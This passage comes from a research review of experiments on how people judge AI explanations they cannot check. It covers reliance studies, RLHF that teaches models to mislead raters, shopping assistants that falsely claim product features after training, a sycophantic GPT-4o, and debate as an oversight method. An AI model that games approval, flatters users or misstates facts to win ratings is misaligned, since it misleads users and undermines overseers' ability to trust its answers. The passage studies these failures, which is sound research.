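Arguments for and against may have worked better because people could compare the two cases. In the researchers' example, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any that R1 had made. If the cases against wrong answers tend to be more specific, a reader could notice the difference without being able to do the integral. The experiment didn't test this. It also wasn't a debate, because one model wrote both cases.

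### Equally good reasons for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's response might include an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had ChatGPT explain why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct, so the explanations for right and wrong answers came from the same model in the same style.

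| Theta's response | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

The ratios are again calculated from the published percentages. Without sources they are below 1, so agreement was evidence that Theta was wrong. This is probably because the researchers wanted questions that most people couldn't answer, and therefore kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. On such questions, people often already believe the wrong answer. A company whose raters did well on ordinary questions could get similar ratios on questions where common sense is misleading.

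Adding an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 5. Palod and colleagues found a similar result with one-sided explanations, using very different questions.

Kim and colleagues also asked people for a rating much closer to the kind raters are paid to give. Participants scored, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Theta's response offered a good justification for its answer. When the response included an explanation but no sources, the average score was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Participants did pay attention to whether there was a justification, since they scored answers without explanations below 3, but their scores carried no information about whether the justified answer was right. When the response also included sources, the averages were 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones, a small difference in the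 right direction.

Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it didn't or when there was no explanation. So explanations can help people who don't know the answer notice a mistake, as long as the explanation contains a sign of the mistake that they can recognize.

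### Confidence and length

Raters usually give a score, which might contain information that a yes-or-no judgement loses. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants how probable it was that a model's answer was correct. Each participant judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. The answers came from three models that are now several years old. The researchers measured how well people separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if people were guessing.

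With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored 59% or 60%. The researchers extracted each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and this scored between 75% and 78%. The probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

We can roughly compare these scores with the ratios above if we assume that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. Someone scoring 59% who accepted three quarters of the right answers would then accept about 64% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.2. A cut-off on the model's own confidence that accepted the same share of right answers would accept about 39% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.9.

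In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. One model's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was correct. But they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the answer and the model's confidence. A model trained on ratings from people like these could raise its ratings by writing longer explanations.

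Participants who answered exam questions also had to choose their own answer after seeing the model's. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% if they had kept it. Their disagreement with the model didn't reflect any knowledge that the model lacked.

People did respond sensibly to wording. They were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The researchers therefore worked out what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, and found that people would separate right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. This would help someone decide whether to trust a chatbot, but it is less useful for certification, because the rater would be passing on the model's own confidence, which a company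 could read directly from the model without hiring anyone.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect when 320 people predicted either whether a pupil would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, and most groups also saw an explanation. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the prediction more often, but reliance on wrong predictions increased at least as much as reliance on right ones. Accuracy did not measurably change, even though participants found out after every decision whether they had been correct. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, explanations slightly lowered people's accuracy.

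### Trust in whoever does the explaining

Explanations might persuade people partly by changing what they think of the source. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested this with human explainers. In their first experiment, 130 people judged five claims, including one that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantine. Half also read an explanation. For the Black Death claim, it said that people kept away from infected neighbours, rats and fleas, and that the rich fled to the country. Average confidence in the claims was 59% without explanations and 70% with them. Yet the Black Death explanation describes how quarantine would have worked and gives no further evidence that it ended the plague.

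In the second experiment, a character named Dave made the claim about the Black Death in conversation, and other characters made the other four. The explanations raised people's confidence in the claims from 51% to 62%, and their estimate of the speaker's reliability from 45% to 58%. In a statistical analysis, the change in perceived reliability accounted for about 90% of the effect on confidence. In a later experiment, which varied the speaker's initial reliability, explanations made more difference when the speaker was unreliable. This suggests that the sources people have least reason to trust gain the most from explaining themselves. Tešić and Hahn didn't compare true claims with false ones, so a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from their results.

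This inference is often reasonable with people, because someone who doesn't know why a claim is true will often struggle to explain it. A fluent explanation is a much weaker sign of knowledge when it comes from a language model. ChatGPT gave Kim and colleagues explanations for both answers to every question, so its ability to explain an answer was no evidence that the answer was right.

People might still learn from experience which models to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right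 answer with some students, always argued for the wrong answer with others, and argued for each answer half the time with the rest. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer.

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of them believed the assistant that had been right in the first four, and 61% believed the one that had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and the two figures were nearly equal, at 90% and 89%.

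The fifth question in these experiments was one the student had been unsure about. In a third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues instead chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| | Switched to the wrong answer, after four right answers | Switched to the wrong answer, after four wrong answers |
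|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. A hint was a single message that stated the answer and gave no reasons. Across all conditions, hints persuaded 17% of students and conversations persuaded 42%, so arguing for the wrong answer more than doubled the share of students who accepted it.

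The students were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the assistant had any track record, it changed students' minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. The students had felt confident about these questions and may have known enough to resist some bad arguments. On the questions they were least sure about, being right gave the assistant no advantage. In the first experiment, it persuaded slightly more of them when it was wrong (82%) than when it was right (76%).

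An assistant instructed to deceive is an extreme case, and a model that makes an honest mistake may defend it less skilfully. But raters who can't verify answers usually get no feedback, like some of the students. Even the students who did get feedback mostly learned about the assistant, which wouldn't help raters judge anonymous responses.

### When the evidence is one click away

One recent experiment seems to contradict the others. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each person saw eight claims, four of which the system got wrong. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a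 percentage for certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.2 |

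The kind of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used either correct or incorrect verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have access to evidence.

The effect of explanations may not differ between the experiments. People who read an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts 4 points more often than people who read none, and Kim and colleagues found an increase of 5 points. With about 70 people in each group, Warren and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. The experiments differ more clearly in the share of wrong answers people accepted, which averaged 36% here, compared with 47% to 58% for the school-leavers and 68% to 83% for the people who used Theta.

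The response options probably explain part of this. People in this experiment could ask for more research if they were unsure about a verdict, whereas the school-leavers had to say yes or no. But caution alone would have reduced acceptance of right answers too. People here used 73% of right verdicts, nearly as many as the 76% that school-leavers accepted after reading a trace, but accepted far fewer wrong ones.

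The documents are a better explanation. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' study, people clicked a link to an outside website for only about a quarter of the responses that had links. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page as the verdict, told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable, and replaced claims that were too hard to understand. In early trials, people focused so much on the documents that they often ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make them pay attention to it.

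So unlike the school-leavers, these participants could do a good deal of checking for themselves. That would explain why the likelihood ratio was about 2 for them and below 1.5 for the school-leavers, though other differences between the tasks may have contributed. Since everyone had the documents, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement was due to them. The best evidence on this is from Kim and colleagues, who varied the sources within one experiment. Adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by 6 when there was one.

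Explanations also seem to have replaced some checking. People without explanations were more likely to open every document (83%) than people in the two groups with them (55% and 57%). Less checking did no measurable harm in this experiment, where the documents were short, relevant and easy to read. It could matter more for the bridging-oxo question, where the explanation already seems complete.

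## Experiments on training models with such ratings

In the experiments described so far, people's judgements had no effect on the explanations they read, but training a model on ratings changes its explanations. Ratings may then become less informative about correctness, because training rewards anything that raises them.

### Two ways to earn more approval

If the model gives 70 right answers out of 100, and raters accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, they approve 81 answers. Training could raise this to 84 by getting the model to answer ten more questions correctly, since 90% of 80 plus 60% of 20 is 84. It could also leave the answers unchanged and make the explanations for the wrong ones slightly more convincing, so that raters accept 21 of the 30 instead of 18. The company would see three more approvals in both cases, but the likelihood ratio of an acceptance would stay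 at 1.5 in the first and fall to 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, in the second.

Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from 60% to 90%. In general, the average reward for being right is the difference between the rates at which raters accept right and wrong answers, which is small when raters can't verify them. The school-leavers who read one-sided explanations accepted right answers only 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

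Training a model on human ratings is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once people aim at it. The law doesn't specify how much accuracy is lost. Being right may be easier than being persuasive for a capable model with all the information it needs, but a model that can't work out the answer can raise its ratings only by being more persuasive.

### Training models to convince readers and programmers

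In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test with human raters. They distinguish three rewards: correctness, which is what developers really want; the human rating, which a person gives under time pressure; and the proxy reward, which is an automatic stand-in for human ratings, usually a reward model. Training raises the proxy reward, and they measured how training changed correctness and human ratings.

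The experiments used two tasks with established answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a short Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

For reading, the researchers trained models with two proxies for human judgement. The task-specific proxy imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The general one imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple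 tests.

Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, rated the reading task, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programming task. The freelancers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after training.

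| Task and proxy reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings, so most of the increase in approval did not reflect better answers. Readers judged answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward less accurately than chance.

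Wen and colleagues don't report how often raters accepted right answers. If about half of the reading answers and a third of the programs were right, their figures imply that the likelihood ratio fell from about 1.4 to between 0.7 and 1.1 for reading, and from about 2.2 to 1.2 for programming. These estimates are crude, partly because the researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

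The raters still took care, but the outputs had changed. Readers used their full three minutes on outputs from both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which readers noticed. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, and its invented quotations were more relevant. Its programs were also harder to read, so programmers relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of them, including one that failed nearly three quarters of the official tests.

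The researchers also trained models by rewarding correctness directly. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than with the proxy rewards. In the reading task, training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself better, and raters often said they were unsure.

### Missing passages

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025) re-examined the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had meant to build on it, and at first they reproduced part of it, with the proxy reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

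The cause was in the code, which cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 before showing them to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model scored arguments without seeing any of the passage, so it could reward them only for sounding right.

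An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage. The paper doesn't discuss this omission and describes the training as a standard procedure.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one setting, reading with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again removed most of the passage, accuracy stayed near chance. They had defined the problem as accuracy falling while the reward rose, and that no longer happened. But a reward that rises while accuracy stays at chance doesn't measure accuracy either, so this test doesn't show that the shortened passages were harmless.

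The first author, Wen, told them that the team had deliberately left the passage out of the reward model's input, because human judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole text either. They replied that those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Wen's team also argued that real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long article, that many developers have to shorten long inputs, and that nobody had told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

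The point about raters is a good one, since a reward model that can't see the passage is in much the same position as a school-leaver judging the bridging-oxo explanation. But it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model being trained. A company that wanted right answers would let its model read the passage, and without it the model could hardly have learned anything except how to persuade.

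The human study, the task-specific reward and the programming task still need repeating. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun them, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. They found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs. These faults are milder, and the programming reward did depend on whether a program worked, at least on simple inputs, so the programming result looks more reliable than the reading results.

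The human measurements also remain valid whatever went wrong in the model's training. People who had the passage in front of them accepted 65% of the trained model's wrong answers. So the experiment shows that a model trained on a signal that can't depend on truth may learn to persuade real people, not only the reward model. It doesn't show that ordinary training on ratings has this effect, or how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

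### When the model has the facts and the rater doesn't

The model and the reward model both lacked the facts in the original reading experiment, and both had them in the rerun. Raters who can't verify an answer, however, often lack information that the model has. Lang and Forré's theory suggests that training can go wrong in that case, and two papers from 2025 test this with simulated raters.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of features for three products, while the customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about the rest. A larger Llama model played the customer. It asked for a feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, decided what to buy, and compared the service with that in another conversation before finding out what it had bought. The researchers also calculated what each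 purchase was worth to the customer. The cheapest suitable product scored 1, a more expensive suitable one less, buying nothing 0, and an unsuitable product −1.

As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. In the main experiment, the average value ended below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the trained assistant said that two of the products had 8K resolution when none did.

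Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then measured how one assistant's claims had changed after training. They varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted and recorded how often the assistant claimed it did.

| The wanted feature, according to the assistant's table | Assistant claimed it was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
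| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

We can treat the assistant's claims as evidence in the same way as a rater's acceptance. Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature that was present as one that was absent. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a "yes" gave a customer very little evidence that the feature was present.

The model still had the information. When the researchers asked it the question in multiple-choice form, the probabilities it gave to each option had changed much less than its claims to customers. Liang and colleagues conclude that training had mainly weakened the connection between what the model could report and what it did report. This is worse for certification than honest ignorance, because more knowledge wouldn't have made the model's explanations more reliable.

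The experiments used simulated customers and small models that are now old, and false good news is especially likely to please customers in a shop. Still, the experiments avoid the main fault in the reading study, because in most cases the assistant had the correct information and could have given it.

*RLHS* also tested a remedy, in which the simulated customer learned whether the product met its needs before giving a rating. Satisfaction and real value then rose together, and the assistants trained this way also did better in an online study with human participants. The remedy gives raters the evidence they were missing, so it works only where a mistake eventually shows. Someone who buys the wrong television can find out by looking at it, but a school-leaver who accepts "five" as the number of bridged compounds may never have reason to reconsider.

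### Scoring explanations by the errors they expose

None of these experiments tested whether the explanations of ordinary, commercially useful models make mistakes easier or harder to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) say an explanation has "error verifiability" if a reader can use it to tell whether the answer is right.

To measure it, they first have a judge assess each answer without its explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers the judge accepted, right answers it rejected, wrong answers it rejected, and wrong answers it accepted. They then have a judge assess the same answers with their explanations, and calculate the share of correct judgements in each group. The score is the unweighted average of the four shares.

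Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| Answer | Judgement without the explanation | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The average across the four groups is 0.60. A judge who accepted every answer would average 0.5, the same as guessing, by scoring 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones. Without the grouping, the explanations would look much better, because judges who read them judged 79 of the 100 answers correctly, though accepting every answer would have been correct for 80.

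The grouping also shows which judgments an explanation changed. In the example, the explanation led judges to reverse four of their ten correct rejections but helped them catch only one of the ten mistakes they had missed.

Zhu and colleagues gave the task to 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English. They used 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight others with them, and could not use scratch paper or a calculator for either set. The students were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them.

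This difference is about four judgements out of roughly 145 in each condition, which could easily be due to chance. The students were also good at the problems, so an explanation could add little. The study shows that explanations don't much help people who can already check the answer, but not how they affect people who can't.

Three small commercial models judged the same 40 answers. They were correct 55.0% of the time when they had to reply at once without an explanation, and 84.8% of the time with the explanation. This difference overstates how much the explanation helps a judge who can't work out the answer. The researchers had chosen the 40 answers so that half were ones on which such instant judgements had failed, so the 55.0% was low by design and some of the improvement would have happened without the explanation.

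### What preference training changed

All the remaining scores come from these three models. They agreed moderately with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For judgements without an explanation, the researchers let the models reason briefly first, because this brought them closer to the students. The scores therefore come from fairly competent artificial judges and may be a poor guide to what would persuade a school-leaver.

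Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through training. Each model first learned to imitate good responses, then went through preference training, in which it learned from pairs of responses to favour the preferred one. During preference training, Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 66% to 82%. But when judges saw explanations, they caught a smaller share of the wrong answers they had accepted without them, down from 71.7% to 60.2%. The researchers suggest that preference training polishes all responses, which removes signs of error from the wrong ones.

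That fall occurred in one group of answers from one model on one set of questions, and the complete figures are more mixed. Averaging the rates for the two groups of right answers, and separately for the two groups of wrong ones, gives acceptance rates like those used earlier. These averages give equal weight to answers that were easy to judge and those that were hard.

| Tulu3.1-8B, question set | Right answers accepted, before and after preference training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Likelihood ratio, before and after |
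|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91% → 93% | 21% → 29% | 4.4 → 3.3 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75% → 83% | 24% → 28% | 3.1 → 3.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65% → 73% | 41% → 43% | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 61% → 70% | 30% → 34% | 2.0 → 2.1 |

Preference training made Tulu's explanations more convincing whether or not the answer was right. Judges accepted more right answers and more wrong ones on all four sets, and the same happened with OLMo. The likelihood ratio fell substantially only on the arithmetic problems, and Tulu's overall error-verifiability score rose on the other three sets.

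Some of the extra wrong answers that judges accepted also have a simpler possible explanation. A model that has become more accurate no longer makes its easiest mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to catch however the model describes them. The researchers also compared versions that other people had trained and released, so they couldn't vary who chose the preferred responses or whether those people could verify them.

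### More accurate models, more convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions and found that the more accurate models tended to score lower. On the general-knowledge questions, OLMo2-7B was right 56% of the time and scored 0.654, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 83% of the time and scored 0.563. When judges saw DeepSeek-V3's explanations, they caught only 5% of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation, and they accepted 72% of the wrong answers they had previously rejected.

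If we again count easy and hard answers equally, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance was about 1.9 for OLMo and 1.15 for DeepSeek. Acceptance would raise the chance that an OLMo answer was right from 56% to about 71%, and the chance for a DeepSeek answer from 83% to about 85%. A user would still do better with DeepSeek, but nearly all of the confidence in an accepted DeepSeek answer would come from the model's record rather than from the judge.

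The trend has exceptions, such as Llama4-Maverick, which was right on 90% of the competition problems and had the highest score of the seven. The trend also rests on very few mistakes in some places. Each set had 200 questions, so Qwen3, which was right on 98% of the competition problems, got only about four wrong, and those four have to fill two of the four groups. Accurate models also fail mostly on hard questions, which are harder for judges too. Separating the quality of the explanations from the difficulty of the questions would require comparing how different models explain the same mistakes.

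### Rewording and outside information

Zhu and colleagues then tried to make the explanations of three small models more useful without changing the answers. They had a model rewrite each explanation as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or more simply. On school arithmetic, every version lowered the score, by up to 0.08. Elsewhere the effects were small and sometimes negative.

They also tried adding expressions of doubt to the explanations in which the model had the least confidence. This usually gained less than 0.02, and adding doubt to every explanation worked about as well, because the model's confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had found such confidence more informative, so its usefulness may depend on the model and the questions.

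Two other methods added information that the original explanation lacked. In one, a model compared the explanation with several other responses to the same question and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score for all three models on both sets of mathematics problems, by 0.02 to 0.08. It did not consistently improve scores on factual questions, perhaps because readers can check a disputed step in a calculation but can't tell which response is right when the dispute is about a fact.

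For factual questions, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim separately, and inserted a visible note wherever it found a mistake or couldn't confirm the claim. The score rose in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.09. The largest effect was on Llama 3.1's wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Of the wrong answers that judges had accepted without an explanation, the judges caught 29% with the original explanation and 51% with the annotated one.

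It makes sense that rewording did so little. If an explanation contains no sign that the answer is wrong, putting the same sentences in a clearer order won't add one. A fact-checker's note can add one, but the reader is then relying on the fact-checker. Judges who reject an answer because a note calls a claim false are right as often as the note is, so someone has to measure how accurate the notes are. A few researchers have instead tried to make reasoning easier to check by training models with rewards for reasoning that a weaker checker can follow.

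The two methods would also treat the bridging-oxo explanation differently. Everything it says about N₂O₃ is true of a structure that exists, so a fact-checker that checked each claim separately might approve them all without mentioning the missing structure. Comparing several responses would expose the problem if some of them counted six compounds, but not if the model answered "five" every time.

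## Experiments in which raters hear two sides or get other help

Adding a fact-checker's notes to explanations helped judges catch mistakes, so a better procedure might partly make up for a rater's inability to verify an answer. The most studied procedure is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. Debate should favour the truth if it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one.

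Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings. Like the school-leaver, the judge has one fluent source and nobody to contradict it. Consultancy is harsher than ordinary rating, though, because the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided.

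### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both procedures in experiments with 507 people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In a pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights weren't viable.

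Judges first gave their view of the general topic, for example whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges began with the wrong view. Judges then chose between the two specific statements. Next, some read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement. Afterwards they chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

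| | Read a debate | Questioned a consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Began right, changed to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Began wrong, changed to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

(The counts of people who changed their minds follow from the published percentages.)

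Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. About a third of the judges who began with the wrong statement corrected themselves, and only a tenth of those who began with the right one abandoned it. Consultancy moved judges from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, yet it raised their confidence more than debate did.

Still, guessing would give 50%, and the debate group started well below that. About 9% of the time, 92 people tossing coins would do at least as well as these judges did after the debate. The result is better evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes judges reliable. If judges do equally well whichever side is right, an accuracy of 57.6% means they accept 57.6% of right answers and 42.4% of wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, about the same as for the school-leavers who read arguments for and against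 an exam answer.

Another group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question after it, and the 58.4% wasn't significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because 58.4% is close to the first group's 57.6%. But the difference between the groups could plausibly be 13 points or more in either direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carries over.

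*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19, a more familiar subject. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy lowered accuracy most among judges who started with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

### Several judges for one debate

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of people who had read the same debate to calculate how groups of three would have voted. Across 72 such groups, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% is the best result for human judges in any of the experiments and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

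Confident judges were right more often after a debate, so weighting their judgements by confidence makes sense. Dropping every judgement below 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. A company couldn't assume this would work for ratings of single explanations, since consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. People who discussed a debate in small groups were no more accurate afterwards (62.2%) than before (63.0%).

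Discussion could even favour the wrong side when the judges were AI models. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, and had them discuss each debate in panels. In panels of seven, outnumbered judges who began with the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those who began with the false belief gave up the wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. Panels of three showed a similar gap (25.8% against 17.7%).

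The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models, but the researchers had also given those judges different personas, so it isn't clear which change mattered. No one has shown such a pattern in the human groups, but the result is a warning for companies that replace human raters with many copies of one model.

### When the debaters have a text the judge can't see

Debate looked much stronger in earlier experiments. Michael and colleagues asked people questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters, many of them from a university debating team, had the full story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two formats.

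Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* but got better results from AI debaters. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. On the same assumption as before, 88% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7.3, close to the 8 that the hospital needed. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the accuracy of AI judges in debates and lowered it in consultancies.

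Those judges couldn't read the story, but they could trust the quotations. A debater with the right answer could often find a sentence that supported it, and the opponent couldn't invent one that contradicted it. In a further test with AI judges, accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues showed them only the arguments, and was highest when they showed them only the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

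*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of question, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate made little or no difference. Where there was a hidden text, judges did best when they could read it themselves. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore come from getting evidence to the judge, which a company could sometimes do without a debate.

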